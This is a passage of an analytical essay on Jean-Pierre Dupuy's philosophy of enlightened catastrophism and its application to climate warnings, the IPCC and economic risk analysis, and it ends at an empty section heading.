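# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on Climate Change and Enlightened Catastrophism

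## What is enlightened catastrophism?

Enlightened catastrophism, also called "enlightened doomsaying" in English, is a way of thinking about disasters that people can foresee but still fail to prevent. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy devised it. He asks people to treat a future catastrophe as a real part of the future, rather than one of several possibilities, so that they act to avoid it. His main cases include climate change and nuclear war, and he took much of the reasoning from nuclear war.

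Jean-Pierre Dupuy, born in 1941, trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and the École des Mines, then taught social and political philosophy at the École polytechnique and at Stanford University. According to a note in the 2004 paperback of his *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, he presented the first version of enlightened catastrophism on 1 March 2001, at the opening session of a seminar on risk run by the French state planning commission. The book came out in 2002 with the subtitle *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("when the impossible is certain"), and Michigan State University Press published the English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, in November 2022. In the first two of its three parts, Dupuy attacks the way industrial societies, and above all economists, talk about risk. He sets out his method in the last part, which Childs, reviewing the translation in *Making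 Catastrophe 'Possible'*, describes as a proposal for a new metaphysics of time.

### The prophet who succeeds is wrong

In *Penser les événements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) starts from two pieces of climate campaigning to explain why anyone would need a metaphysics of time to deal with carbon emissions. At the end of the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the former US vice-president Al Gore imagines future generations asking what their parents were thinking of, and why they did not wake up while they still could. Gore tells the audience that they have to hear this question now. The second example is Greenpeace's posters for the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. According to a dispatch from the city by UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, each poster showed a world leader as they might look in 2020, including a grey-haired Barack Obama, apologising for having failed to stop catastrophic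 climate change. Greenpeace wrote that it hoped the advertisements would "predict the wrong future", and that there was still time to change it.

Dupuy supposes that most people at the summit took "change the future" for an ordinary phrase, but he sees a dilemma in it. If the future already is what it will be, nobody can change it, and if it is nothing until it arrives, there is nothing yet to change. The slogan still seems meaningful, and Dupuy guesses that campaigners use such contorted language because they want their audience to treat the future as real enough for its judgment to matter today.

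He connects that verdict with what philosophers call moral luck. If an urn holds two black balls for every white one, black is the right bet even if a white ball is drawn. The outcome does affect the judgement in a case from *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (Dupuy, 2003), in which a drunk driver brakes late at a red light and skids over a pedestrian crossing. The law and ordinary morality judge him more harshly if he kills a child there than if the crossing is empty, although his driving is the same. Dupuy argues that humanity's choice of how to develop can also be judged by its outcome. Nobody can know the verdict beforehand, but there is still time to make sure that no descendant has cause to say "too late".

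Dupuy takes the problem from the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people prophesy doom in order to keep it from coming true. Jonas added that it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because the worst did not happen, since their blunder may be their merit. Dupuy quotes the passage in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) and concludes that an effective prophet of doom has to be a false prophet, who publicly announces a future that will not happen because of the announcement. He calls this the Jonah paradox ("Jonas" is also the French form of the biblical name). In the Bible, God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares them. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah had first run away from the task because he foresaw this outcome.

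A traffic forecast raises no such difficulty. The French service Bison futé forecasts jams on the busiest holiday dates in the hope that some drivers will stay at home or leave at another hour. It describes only what the roads would be like if nobody changed plans, so an empty motorway does not refute it. Climate scenarios look similarly conditional. In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores (2022) points to an IPCC chart on which warming this century ranges from about 1.5 °C to nearly 5 °C, depending on policy. Dupuy has no logical objection to such conditional forecasts, but he complains that they lack force.

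Jonas had seen the weakness and responded by proposing a duty. As Gillouard (2020) reconstructs his argument in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, Jonas held that when the survival of humanity is at stake, we must treat the worst possibility as a certainty when we decide. Dupuy thinks this relies too much on a fear that people do not feel. As long as they regard the disaster as one possibility among others, they may know all about it without believing in it, and a duty to be afraid does not make them believe. He wants to change how people think about time so that they no longer see the disaster as merely possible.

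### Occurring time and projected time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time, in which the future branches like a tree, "occurring time". At each fork people act, one branch becomes actual, and the others remain things that could have happened. Prevention fits this picture because someone can see a bad branch and take another, and it remains true that the bad one was possible. The problem, for Dupuy, is that there always seems to be some branch that avoids the disaster, whatever anyone does.

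Gillouard's account of the 2002 book distinguishes two ways the future can depend on the present, which the tree combines. In occurring time, the future depends on the present causally, because what people do brings it about, and counterfactually, because it would have been different had they acted otherwise. Projected time keeps only the causal link. People still produce the future by acting, but they reason as though it would have been the same whatever they had done. The story of Oedipus has this structure, since neither his parents' efforts nor his own change what the oracle foretold.

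If the future is fixed, the past must be consistent with it. Shores, writing in Ankara, gives the example that being in New York at that moment would have ruled out being in Ankara a second earlier. Where someone is now does not cause where they were before, but we can infer from it where they must have been. Dupuy draws projected time as a loop with two arrows. The arrow from past to future represents causal production, and the one from future to past represents anticipation and the reactions to it.

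In projected time, an event that is part of neither the present nor the future is impossible, because there are no unrealized alternatives. Prudence therefore cannot take the form of prevention, since preventing an event makes it a possibility that never came about.

This is a strange thing to believe, but Dupuy partly defends it by pointing to how people already talk. Before a striking event, they think it can be avoided, and afterwards they say it had to happen. The philosopher Henri Bergson held that an event creates its own possibility when it occurs, and Dupuy extends this idea to necessity. One of his examples is a pollster's statement in January 1995 that if Édouard Balladur won the French presidency in May, one could say that the election had been decided before it took place. Jacques Chirac won, so the statement was never false. If Balladur had won, his victory would have looked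 inevitable from January on.

The method deliberately uses this hindsight. One imagines being at a point after the catastrophe and looking back at it as both necessary and improbable. Dupuy likes to illustrate this with the philosopher Günther Anders's retelling of the story of Noah. Noah appears in sackcloth and ashes, mourning the people who will drown tomorrow, and tells the crowd that the day after tomorrow the flood will be something that has been. That evening some of them come to help build the ark, so that the prediction may become false.

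It is harder to say how literally Dupuy means all this. Shores cites a 2013 talk at Stanford in which Dupuy required only that a metaphysics be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand, much as the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought one might choose a geometry for its convenience. Dupuy sounds more committed in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper given in 2005, where he calls it a "sheer logical fallacy" to infer from free will that the future is unreal. The more modest view is easier to defend, and it means that projected time should be judged by whether it is consistent and whether it moves people to act.

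In Dupuy's sense, a future event can be necessary without being certain, and may even be improbable. In 2020 he rejected as absurd the slogan, which the collapsologists had credited to him, that regarding a catastrophe as certain gives the best chance of avoiding it. The subtitle of his own book, *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("When the impossible is certain"), makes the distinction harder to keep.

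### The fixed point

In projected time, a forecaster has to allow for the effects of the forecast itself. If F(a) is the future that results when a forecaster announces a and people react, then a fixed point is an announcement for which F(a) = a, meaning that people's reactions bring about what was announced. For example, in a hypothetical economy, firms respond to a growth forecast of g per cent by investing so that actual growth is 1 + g/2 per cent. A forecast of 4 per cent then leads to 3 per cent growth, and a forecast of 1 per cent leads to 1.5 per cent. The only forecast that comes true is 2 per cent, since 1 + 2/2 = 2.

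According to Dupuy, the biblical prophet solves a problem of this sort. The prophet claims to read the future from God's word, but has worked out how the listeners will respond and chosen a future that their response will produce. Dupuy calls this a ruse and says it works better when the listeners do not know they are part of it.

In a more democratic form, a group acts as its own prophet. Dupuy's example is French economic planning as Pierre Massé conceived it. The economist Roger Guesnerie summed up its aim as arriving, through consultation and study, at an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to prompt the actions that would make it real. Everyone then takes the plan as a fixed reference point, while knowing that it depends on what they do. Forecasting the future and adopting it as a goal come to the same thing. Dupuy insists on credibility because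 without it any utopia would do. If no firm believes a plan for 10 per cent growth, none will change its investment, and the plan will not bring about the growth it forecasts.

Dupuy also writes down the reverse of this formula, in which the aim is an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to set off the actions that would prevent it. He rejects this version immediately. Let C be the catastrophe and N its absence. If people are told to expect C and believe it, they act, so the result is N. If they are told to expect N, they relax, so the result is C. Neither announcement comes true. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said much the same of war in 1949. According to Jaspers, people who are sure that war is coming help to bring it on, and those who are sure of peace grow careless and drift into war.

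Shores asks why Dupuy does not fix a future without a catastrophe, which people living in projected time would then have to bring about. The question is fair as far as the planning example goes. The answer must be that a firm that expects growth invests, and so helps to cause it, whereas a government that expects a safe climate may conclude that it has nothing to do.

Projected time makes the contradiction worse than it would be for a traffic forecaster. If the catastrophe does not happen, then in projected time it was never in the future and was never possible. People would have coordinated their efforts to prevent something that could not have happened.

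### "But for one accident"

Dupuy repairs the inverted formula by adding a qualification. The image of the future should set off the actions that would prevent the catastrophe, *à un accident près* ("but for one accident"). The loop must close imperfectly, because some trace of the disaster has to stay in the future for people to react to. Their reactions keep it from being more than a trace.

Dupuy gives the accident a small weight, ε. If ε is 0.01, the announced future contains the catastrophe with weight 0.01 and its absence with weight 0.99, and the deterrent works with weight 0.99. If ε is 0.001, it works with weight 0.999. Its effectiveness approaches 1 as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0 it does not work at all, because in projected time a catastrophe with no place in the future is impossible and cannot frighten anybody.

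The argument depends entirely on that break. Dupuy says the deterrent works with probability 1−ε *because* it fails with probability ε, and he concedes that in occurring time this would be a tautology. Brakes that fail once in a hundred times work the other ninety-nine, but the failures don't help them work, and brakes that never fail are better. In projected time, the remaining probability of failure is a condition of success. Dupuy adds that the accident is already written into time, like a slip of the pen, and must not become a second branch that events might or might not take.

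Dupuy compares this to criminal law, where, as he rightly observes, some people have to break the law and be punished before everyone believes that crime is not worth it. But criminal law needs no loop in time, because the public sees many actual crimes and punishments and learns from that record. By Dupuy's own account, each great catastrophe is a singular event, so no such record exists, and it is not obvious how a weight of 0.01 in an announced future could replace it. For nuclear war, his answer is the near misses of the Cold War.

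A further difficulty is the size of ε. Suppose ε is an ordinary probability, the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent without a warning, and each percentage point of risk that a forecaster announces leads people to remove one point of actual risk. The only forecast that comes true is then 25 per cent, because 50 − 25 = 25. For the forecast to settle at 1 per cent, each announced point would have to remove 49. A consistent forecast exists in both cases, so the repair removes the contradiction, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining risk to be small. That depends on how strongly people react to warnings, and Dupuy started from the problem that they react weakly.

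Dupuy would object that this calculation reintroduces the tree of possible futures, but Gillouard thinks that Dupuy does so himself. Telling people that the catastrophe is inevitable, and also that vigilance can put it off indefinitely, makes them picture two futures, one in which it strikes and one in which they avoid it for as long as they keep watch. Gillouard doubts that calling the pair a "superposition" makes any practical difference, and concludes that the plurality of possible futures, which Dupuy blamed for Jonas's failure, has returned. Shores raises a similar worry. If one date after another passes without the disaster, the predictions and the actual course of events together begin to look like a record of branches not taken. I find no reply to either point in Dupuy's sketches of the argument, which refer the reader to more technical work for the full solution.

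Dupuy called ε a probability in 2003 and again in 2010, adding in a note both times that ε and 1−ε behave like probabilities in quantum mechanics, where a system can be in a superposition of two states. In 2020 he wrote that uncertainty of this kind cannot have probabilities at all. Probabilities presuppose an "or", meaning that the catastrophe either happens or does not, while a necessary future contains only an "and", because it includes both the catastrophe and its absence. He kept the word "superposition" but did not pursue the comparison with physics, which he said would raise too many problems.

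The later position is more consistent, since Dupuy had denied from the start that the accident was one branch of a fork. It also removes most of the arithmetic, because if ε is not a probability, 0.01 does not mean one chance in a hundred and 0.99 no longer measures how well the deterrent works. Dupuy still claims that the weight of the catastrophe must be as small as possible without being zero; for a disaster on the scale of a world nuclear war, he says "infinitesimal". He does not explain how so small a weight could make the disaster credible to people who already discount it. The tone of the prophecy also changed. In 2003 the image of the future had to be repulsive, but by 2020 Dupuy wanted an announcement of happiness in which the misfortune shows only as a watermark.

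## Why do climate warnings fail, and what does Dupuy say of the IPCC?

Dupuy argues that climate warnings fail because people do not believe what they know. In 2003 he wrote that the real obstacle to action is "the impossibility of believing that the worst is going to happen". The precautionary principle rests on the assumption that governments hesitate because the science is uncertain, but he considered uncertainty at most an alibi. He noted that before anyone spoke of precaution, governments also failed to prevent dangers they knew about. They waited for the disaster before acting, as if only its arrival entitled them to foresee it.

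In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy writes that scientists had told the world about global warming more than a quarter of a century earlier, but were "crying out in the wilderness". An older case, the 1972 Club of Rome report on the limits to growth, came up when Eltchaninoff (2024) brought Dupuy together with the novelist Abel Quentin in *Action contre la fin*. The report was an early ecological warning that met with scepticism, and Quentin's *Cabane* invents lives for the people who wrote it.

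### Probable and impossible

Dupuy's favourite example is Henri Bergson's reaction to learning, on 4 August 1914, that Germany had declared war on France. Until then, Bergson recalled, war had seemed to him "at once probable and impossible". When it came he was appalled, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily something so enormous had passed from the abstract to the concrete. Dupuy thinks people normally experience catastrophe this way. They can judge a disaster likely without regarding it as something that could really happen, and once it has happened they soon see it as part of the ordinary course of events.

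The description is good, and many people will recognise it, but it is weak evidence. Bergson published the memory in 1932, and Dupuy himself holds that a catastrophe changes how people see the time before it.

A second idea, which is easier to test, is the "inverse principle of risk evaluation", that a community admits a risk exists only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. Dupuy credits the principle to "an English researcher". *Living with uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) names him as David Fleming, who wrote on the economics of precaution in 1996. By this principle, people deny the danger of climate change because admitting it would put in question everything they have learned to call progress.

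An American experiment supports a similar idea. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) gave people a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans accepted the temperature forecast, compared with 55 per cent when it was a free-market policy. Democrats' answers hardly changed. So an unwelcome solution can make people doubt the problem, though which solutions they find unwelcome depends on their politics. Fleming's principle, as Dupuy uses it, however, concerns a whole community facing a leap into the unknown.

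Dupuy and Grinbaum also look for the source of disbelief in the psychology of choice. They begin with floods in India, where a study found "a distinct attitude of indifference towards the warnings", and the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, which surprised people despite accurate risk assessments and efforts to educate the public. These are weak examples of disbelief. The Indian study concerned squatters on the bed of the Yamuna river, who may have believed the warnings but had nowhere else to live.

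Dupuy and Grinbaum then turn to laboratory choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with seven white and seven black balls, or from one with fourteen balls in unknown proportions. Ellsberg found that many prefer the first urn, although someone free to pick the colour has no worse a chance with the second. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people dislike not knowing, and that this dislike becomes paralysis when they are allowed to do nothing. On their account, people do nothing about a unique catastrophe because they have no past experience to go on. But the people in Ellsberg's puzzle did choose, and the step from choosing the urn with known proportions to ignoring a flood warning is Dupuy and Grinbaum's own.

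The other experiment they use, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, bears more directly on climate policy. When people were offered a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, 78 per cent took the sure $30. When they were offered a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent chose the $45. In a third version, players had a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose beforehand between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45 at that stage. The overall odds are the same as in the second version, since a quarter of 80 per cent is 20 per cent, yet 74 per cent chose the "sure" $30.

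Dupuy and Grinbaum see the same illusion in the argument that countries should protect growth first because a strong economy would certainly help if a climate disaster came. That benefit is certain only once the disaster has come. The opposing argument, that growth makes the disaster more likely, is only about probabilities, and they expect it to lose.

### Experts, governments and the public

Besides disbelief, Dupuy gives a more political explanation. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he wrote that the experts know what is coming but do not think it is their job to tell the public, because they do not want to cause a panic. They inform one government after another, in vain. Most politicians lack scientific training and do not look more than a few years ahead or beyond their national borders.

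Dupuy had some chance to see this for himself. He advised French government bodies on technology for a long time and chaired an ethics committee on nuclear safety, according to *Time and Catastrophe*, an interview with him. The picture may fit the engineers of the French state, but it does not fit the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, because the IPCC publishes its reports and presents them to the press. Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves describe the IPCC differently, writing that its experts want to influence politicians and "beyond, the peoples themselves", and hope to change at least "the climate of opinion".

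The political account can also hold even if everyone believes the warnings. A minister may be fully convinced that the seas will rise and still leave the cost of preventing it to a successor or another country.

### Do people disbelieve?

Surveys give little support to the simplest form of the claim. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) report interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their governments to do more. When asked how many of their compatriots would contribute, they guessed 43 per cent on average. If people hold back because they think others will, a more vivid picture of the catastrophe would not obviously correct that belief.

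Dupuy could fairly answer that it is easy to tell an interviewer one would pay, and that he means the sort of belief on which people act. But if failing to act is the evidence that people do not believe, then disbelief cannot also explain why they fail to act. Supporting the claim would require evidence of belief other than the action itself, and then a test of whether more belief leads to more action.

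The closest thing to such a test is a trial that Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious number-checking task that got real trees planted. Making climate change feel closer raised belief most, by 2.3 per cent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 per cent. Messages meant to arouse negative emotions raised sharing by 12.1 per cent. No intervention led people to plant more trees, and several, including the negative messages, led them to plant fewer.

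The letter resembles Al Gore's question from future generations, which Dupuy admires, so its small success counts slightly in his favour. The gloomy messages resemble an ordinary prophecy of doom, and people shared them but did no more work. Still, a few minutes at a screen can't show what would happen if a whole society came to treat the disaster as part of its future. The changes in belief were also so small that one would hardly expect them to affect the number of trees.

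There is better evidence that people give the same information more or less weight depending on its form. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw gradually rising temperatures, while others saw whether a lake had frozen each winter. The two records reflected equivalent trends, but people who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be moderately greater (by 0.4 of a standard deviation). Follow-up work suggested that they perceived a sudden break where the trend was gradual. These results lend some support to Dupuy's distinction between knowing and believing, although the experiments measured judgment, not action.

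### Objective uncertainty

We know that warming is real and that humans cause much of it, but Dupuy thinks its effects are objectively uncertain. Objective uncertainty belongs to the phenomena, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in our knowledge. He complains that French people who accept climate science often answer sceptics by saying that there is no uncertainty at all. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, calls this a gross category error.

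Dupuy uses the throw of a die to explain the difference between ignorance and objective uncertainty. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict the result, but no amount of research will give humans such powers, so he counts the uncertainty as objective. He finds the same kind of limit in ecosystems, which absorb damage up to a threshold and then change abruptly, so the warning comes too late. He remarks that an engineer who designed such a machine would lose his job. In technical systems, feedback loops can turn a small early accident into something like destiny. Prediction also has a logical limit, because nobody can predict an event that depends on future knowledge without already having that knowledge.

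The IPCC makes a similar distinction between what it knows and what it does not. In its 2021 report, it called the human influence on warming "unequivocal" and attached levels of confidence and likelihood to much of the rest. But some of the uncertainty has turned out to be epistemic, meaning that research can reduce it. In 2013 the panel put the likely eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and by 2021 research had narrowed this range to 2.5 to 4 °C. Dupuy's argument is stronger for tipping points, though nobody has shown that research could never find their thresholds.

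Dupuy has not always kept to the distinction himself. In 2003 he said that discoveries of new fossil reserves no longer delayed the end of cheap fuel, that extraction had reached its technical limits, and that the industrial way of life could hardly last another fifty years. "Nothing in what I have just said is uncertain", he added. A few years later American companies began producing oil and gas from shale on an enormous scale, so people who had doubted that part of his warning were not refusing to believe something they knew.

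Much of the uncertainty about future warming comes from human choices. Dupuy and Grinbaum note that projections for 2100 ranged from 1.5 to 6 °C of warming, and that half of this spread came from not knowing what policies governments would adopt. That share is still about right, or a little low. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a full range of 1.0 to 5.7 °C for the end of the century across five emissions scenarios. The best estimates for the lowest and highest scenarios were 1.4 and 4.4 °C, so the choice of scenario alone accounts for 3 of the 4.7 degrees of spread.

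Dupuy and Grinbaum object that modellers treat policy as an outside variable, trying several values and reporting the warming that follows from each. But policy depends partly on what people expect, and their expectations depend partly on the published projections. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this the missing "motivational" link. They want to replace scenarios with projected time because, once this link is included, the forecast becomes one of the causes of what it predicts.

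The observation is sound. The IPCC does not say how likely each scenario is, and no one can learn from a set of conditional projections which scenario the projections themselves will help bring about. It is less clear that the solution is to assume a single fixed future. A modeller could also build a branching model in which policy responds to warnings, and estimate how strong that response is.

### The sailor in the fog

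Dupuy's other account of uncertainty comes from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who studied fractal distributions. These give extreme events far more weight than the bell curve does. Dupuy explained in 2010 that the defining property of a fractal distribution is that the average of all values above a given value is always the same multiple of it. If the multiple for incomes is 1.3, people who earn more than the minimum wage earn on average 1.3 times the minimum wage, and people who earn more than a particular bank trader earn on average 1.3 times what the trader does. Height doesn't follow this pattern, since people taller than two metres are on average only a few centimetres taller than that.

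Dupuy takes his explanation of the usual cause from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If ten thousand tokens fall at random into a hundred cups, most cups will end up with about a hundred each. But if a cup attracts more tokens the more it already holds, a few cups will end up with enormous numbers.

Mandelbrot published his fable about such distributions in 1975. A region under permanent fog contains ponds, lakes and oceans, whose sizes follow a fractal distribution. A sailor crossing one of them can't see the far shore until it is a day's sail away. Suppose the multiple is again 1.3, so the expected length of the whole voyage is always 1.3 times the time already sailed. After 10 days the sailor should expect a voyage of 13 days, with 3 still to go. After 40 days the expected total is 52, with 12 to go. Each day without a shore is evidence that this is a large body of water, so the sailor has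 good reason to think the end is further off than ever until the shore comes into view.

The chance that a voyage lasts longer than *t* days is proportional to *t* to the power −*a*, and the multiple is *a*/(*a* − 1), so a multiple of 1.3 makes *a* about 4.33. The chance that the voyage ends within the next day is then about 34 per cent after 10 days and 10 per cent after 40.

In 2010 Dupuy drew the moral that the more objective reason one has for optimism, the more one should be on guard, because the end is probably near. But in the fable, the end becomes less likely to be near as the voyage goes on. Dupuy also makes a better argument, that growing caution can be justified if a late end does more damage than an early one, as when a financial bubble has had longer to inflate.

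The fable is also hard to apply to the climate. The sailor needs to know how the sizes of the waters are distributed, which requires data on many waters. Dupuy insists elsewhere that each of the catastrophes ahead is a singular event and not a random draw. River floods and storms recur, and a fractal distribution may describe them well, but there are no earlier cases from which to estimate a distribution for a single, unrepeated change in the planet's climate.

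### Does the edge recede?

Dupuy nevertheless makes two such claims about the IPCC. The first is that technological optimism is self-reinforcing, and that the panel's April 2022 report encouraged it. He calls the report especially catastrophist, but says it left open a happy ending through technology, naming geoengineering and nanotechnology, and that this was enough to make ecological concern disappear from the French presidential campaign.

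The report did give technology a large role. It called some removal of carbon dioxide from the air "unavoidable" if emissions are to reach net zero. It proposed this in addition to cutting emissions, and estimated that changes in demand could cut emissions in sectors such as transport, buildings and food by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050. Dupuy's claim that the report affected the campaign is harder to accept. The IPCC published the report on 4 April, six days before the first round of voting. By then the campaign had been running for months, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had dominated the news since February. Dupuy cites no poll showing that concern fell after the report came out.

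His second claim is more substantial. He writes that the IPCC has for many years given us a few years to act, that the edge of the abyss seems to move back as we advance, and that we will still be crying that there is time when we reach it.

In 2007 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, said, "If there's no action before 2012, that's too late." In that year's IPCC report, the scenarios that held warming to between 2.0 and 2.4 °C had emissions peaking by 2015 at the latest. In the 2022 report, the pathways that kept warming below 2 °C had emissions peaking before 2025. The two reports defined their temperature limits differently, so the comparison is rough, but the deadline for about two degrees moved roughly ten years later because modellers had to start from a later date and higher emissions. The newer pathways make up for the delay by cutting emissions more steeply or removing more carbon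 dioxide later.

The best-known deadline dates from 2018, when newspapers reported that the world had twelve years left. They took this from an IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5 °C, a goal that governments had added in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The report found that meeting this goal would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030, compared with about 25 per cent for 2 °C. In this case, the date changed because the target had become stricter. Someone who remembers only "a few years left" from both 2007 and 2018 will think the same warning was repeated, although the two concerned different amounts of warming.

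With the target held fixed, the numbers change in the opposite way to the sailor's. The IPCC estimated that from the start of 2020 the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, which was about twelve years' worth at 40 billion tonnes a year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) put the remainder at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025, or about three years' worth. The estimated time left had fallen by about nine years in only five, partly because scientists had revised their estimates.

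A tipping point is closer to Mandelbrot's hidden shore, since nobody knows exactly where it lies. But the sailor's inference does not apply to it. Forty days without land are evidence of a wide sea only because the sailor knows how common wide seas are. If the planet has warmed by more than a degree without crossing a particular threshold, this shows that the threshold is higher, but not how much higher.

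## What does Dupuy think of economic and technical remedies?

Economists usually use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on protecting against a danger. They put a money value on the harm a measure would prevent, subtract what the measure costs, and recommend it if the result is positive. Dupuy thinks this fails for the climate because ecosystems change abruptly at certain thresholds. Dupuy and Grinbaum call the analysis "useless" far from a threshold, because pollution seems to do no harm there and so there is no cost to count. They call it "meaningless" near one, because crossing would do so much harm that all that matters is not to cross. The problem is made worse by the fact that nobody knows where the thresholds lie.

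That last point weakens the argument more than Dupuy allows. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 5 °C of warming, and crossing it would cost 300 trillion dollars. Each tenth of a degree in that range then has a one-in-thirty chance of crossing the threshold, so avoiding that much warming is worth 10 trillion dollars. When the threshold's location is unknown, the expected damage rises gradually with warming, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle it.

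Dupuy would answer that "equally likely" is an invented probability. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where probabilities come from observed frequencies, from uncertainty, where they do not. In the 1950s Leonard Savage's theory of choice removed the distinction. For Savage, probabilities express only the consistency of a person's choices, so anyone who does not know the odds can assign some and calculate as if they came from a roulette wheel. Dupuy objects that a unique catastrophe has no frequency from which to derive a probability.

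Dupuy's own rule depends on a guess, as does the price in the example. No record supports the even odds used there, and different odds would give a different price. But according to Dupuy and Grinbaum, as the thresholds approach it is imperative to stay out of the critical area "at any cost". Since nobody knows where the thresholds are, the rule, read strictly, forbids any further warming. A government that gives itself until 2050 to stop emitting has decided that the risk of crossing a threshold before then is worth taking.

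### Precaution at an acceptable cost

Dupuy makes the same complaint about the precautionary principle. Under France's Barnier law of 1995, a lack of certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage to the environment, "at an economically acceptable cost". Dupuy and Grinbaum object that a measure can't be proportionate to damage nobody knows, and that nobody can work out what adequate prevention would cost. If the cost proves unacceptable, the law gives no way to choose between the health of the economy and preventing the catastrophe. They write that in practice the principle is little more than "a glorified version" of cost-benefit analysis.

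The wording they attacked is still in force in the French Environment Code. The Environment Charter, which became part of the constitution in 2005, has a separate version of the principle that does not mention cost. It calls for "provisional and proportionate" measures, so someone still has to decide what is proportionate.

Dupuy also finds a logical gap in the principle. It applies when people know they are uncertain, but they may not know it. He compares this to the blind spot of the eye, where we do not see that we do not see. For example, industry used the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer for some forty years before anyone suspected the harm. Precaution could not have helped in those years, but neither could enlightened catastrophism, since people cannot treat a disaster as real if nobody has thought of it. People do, however, know about the danger of global warming.

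Dupuy's ethical objection is based on moral luck. Cost-benefit analysis judges a decision by what people knew when they made it, as with the bet on the urn. It leaves out the outcome, which affects how harshly we judge the drunk driver. Dupuy adds a sober driver who has done nothing wrong but will still judge himself differently if he has killed a child. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a painter called Gauguin leaves his wife and children for Tahiti in the hope of becoming a genius. Williams argued that only success, which depends partly on luck, could justify this choice, and Dupuy puts humanity in the same position.

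Dupuy knows that people have used the idea for bad causes. He recalls that Adolf Eichmann's lawyer described his client's crimes as the kind for which people are decorated if they win and sent to the gallows if they lose.

Moral luck is a limited criticism of economics. The outcome may change how we judge the driver afterwards, but the advice beforehand is the same either way and depends on the chance of hitting someone. Gauguin gets no advice at all. Dupuy can fairly say that people who expect to be judged by the outcome will give special weight to the worst one. Economists can also give it that weight, and one has done so for the climate.

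### Weitzman's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) started from 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Together, they suggested about a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10 °C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and other soils.

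Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2 °C. With feedbacks of strength *g*, the warming is 1.2/(1 − *g*), and the extra releases add about 0.067 to *g*. This raises a mid-range estimate of 3 °C to 3.6 °C, as *g* goes from 0.6 to 0.667, but it raises an estimate of 7 °C to 11.5 °C, as *g* goes from about 0.83 to 0.90. Weitzman rounded his results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

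Statisticians say that a distribution whose extremes keep this much probability has a fat tail. For example, a loss of 1 might have a chance of one in two, a loss of 3 a chance of one in four, a loss of 9 a chance of one in eight, and so on. These add 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125 to the expected loss, and each further term is larger than the last, so the total has no limit. An economist can ignore everything beyond some point in a thin-tailed distribution, because the chances shrink fast enough, but with a fat tail the answer can depend on where the economist stops adding.

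Weitzman got a finite answer by putting a very large value on the survival of civilisation, much as economists put a value on a human life when they assess road safety. Climate policy then becomes mainly insurance against catastrophe, and economists' long-running disagreement about how heavily to discount the future matters less. He thought this could turn the usual policy advice "on its head".

Economists can take extreme risks seriously within their theory. When Weitzman did so, he ended up closer to Dupuy than to the economists Dupuy attacks, but his result depends on a value for civilisation that nobody can observe. Nordhaus (2010), an economist who had built one of the first models of climate and the economy, objected that society's expected loss is unlimited only "under limited conditions". He also accepted that where those conditions hold, standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis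 "cannot be applied". Dupuy draws the same conclusion about these tools, and the disagreement is over whether climate change meets the conditions. Weitzman replied in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that it was implausible that catastrophic events would make little difference to the economics.

The estimated chance of extreme warming has fallen since 2009, because research has narrowed the range of estimates. In 2021 the IPCC considered it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring between 2 and 5 °C of warming, which leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 5 °C. Weitzman's formula converts 5 °C to 6.9 °C, which would still be a catastrophe but is well below the 11.5 °C it gave for his older figure of 7 °C.

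### Kyoto and after

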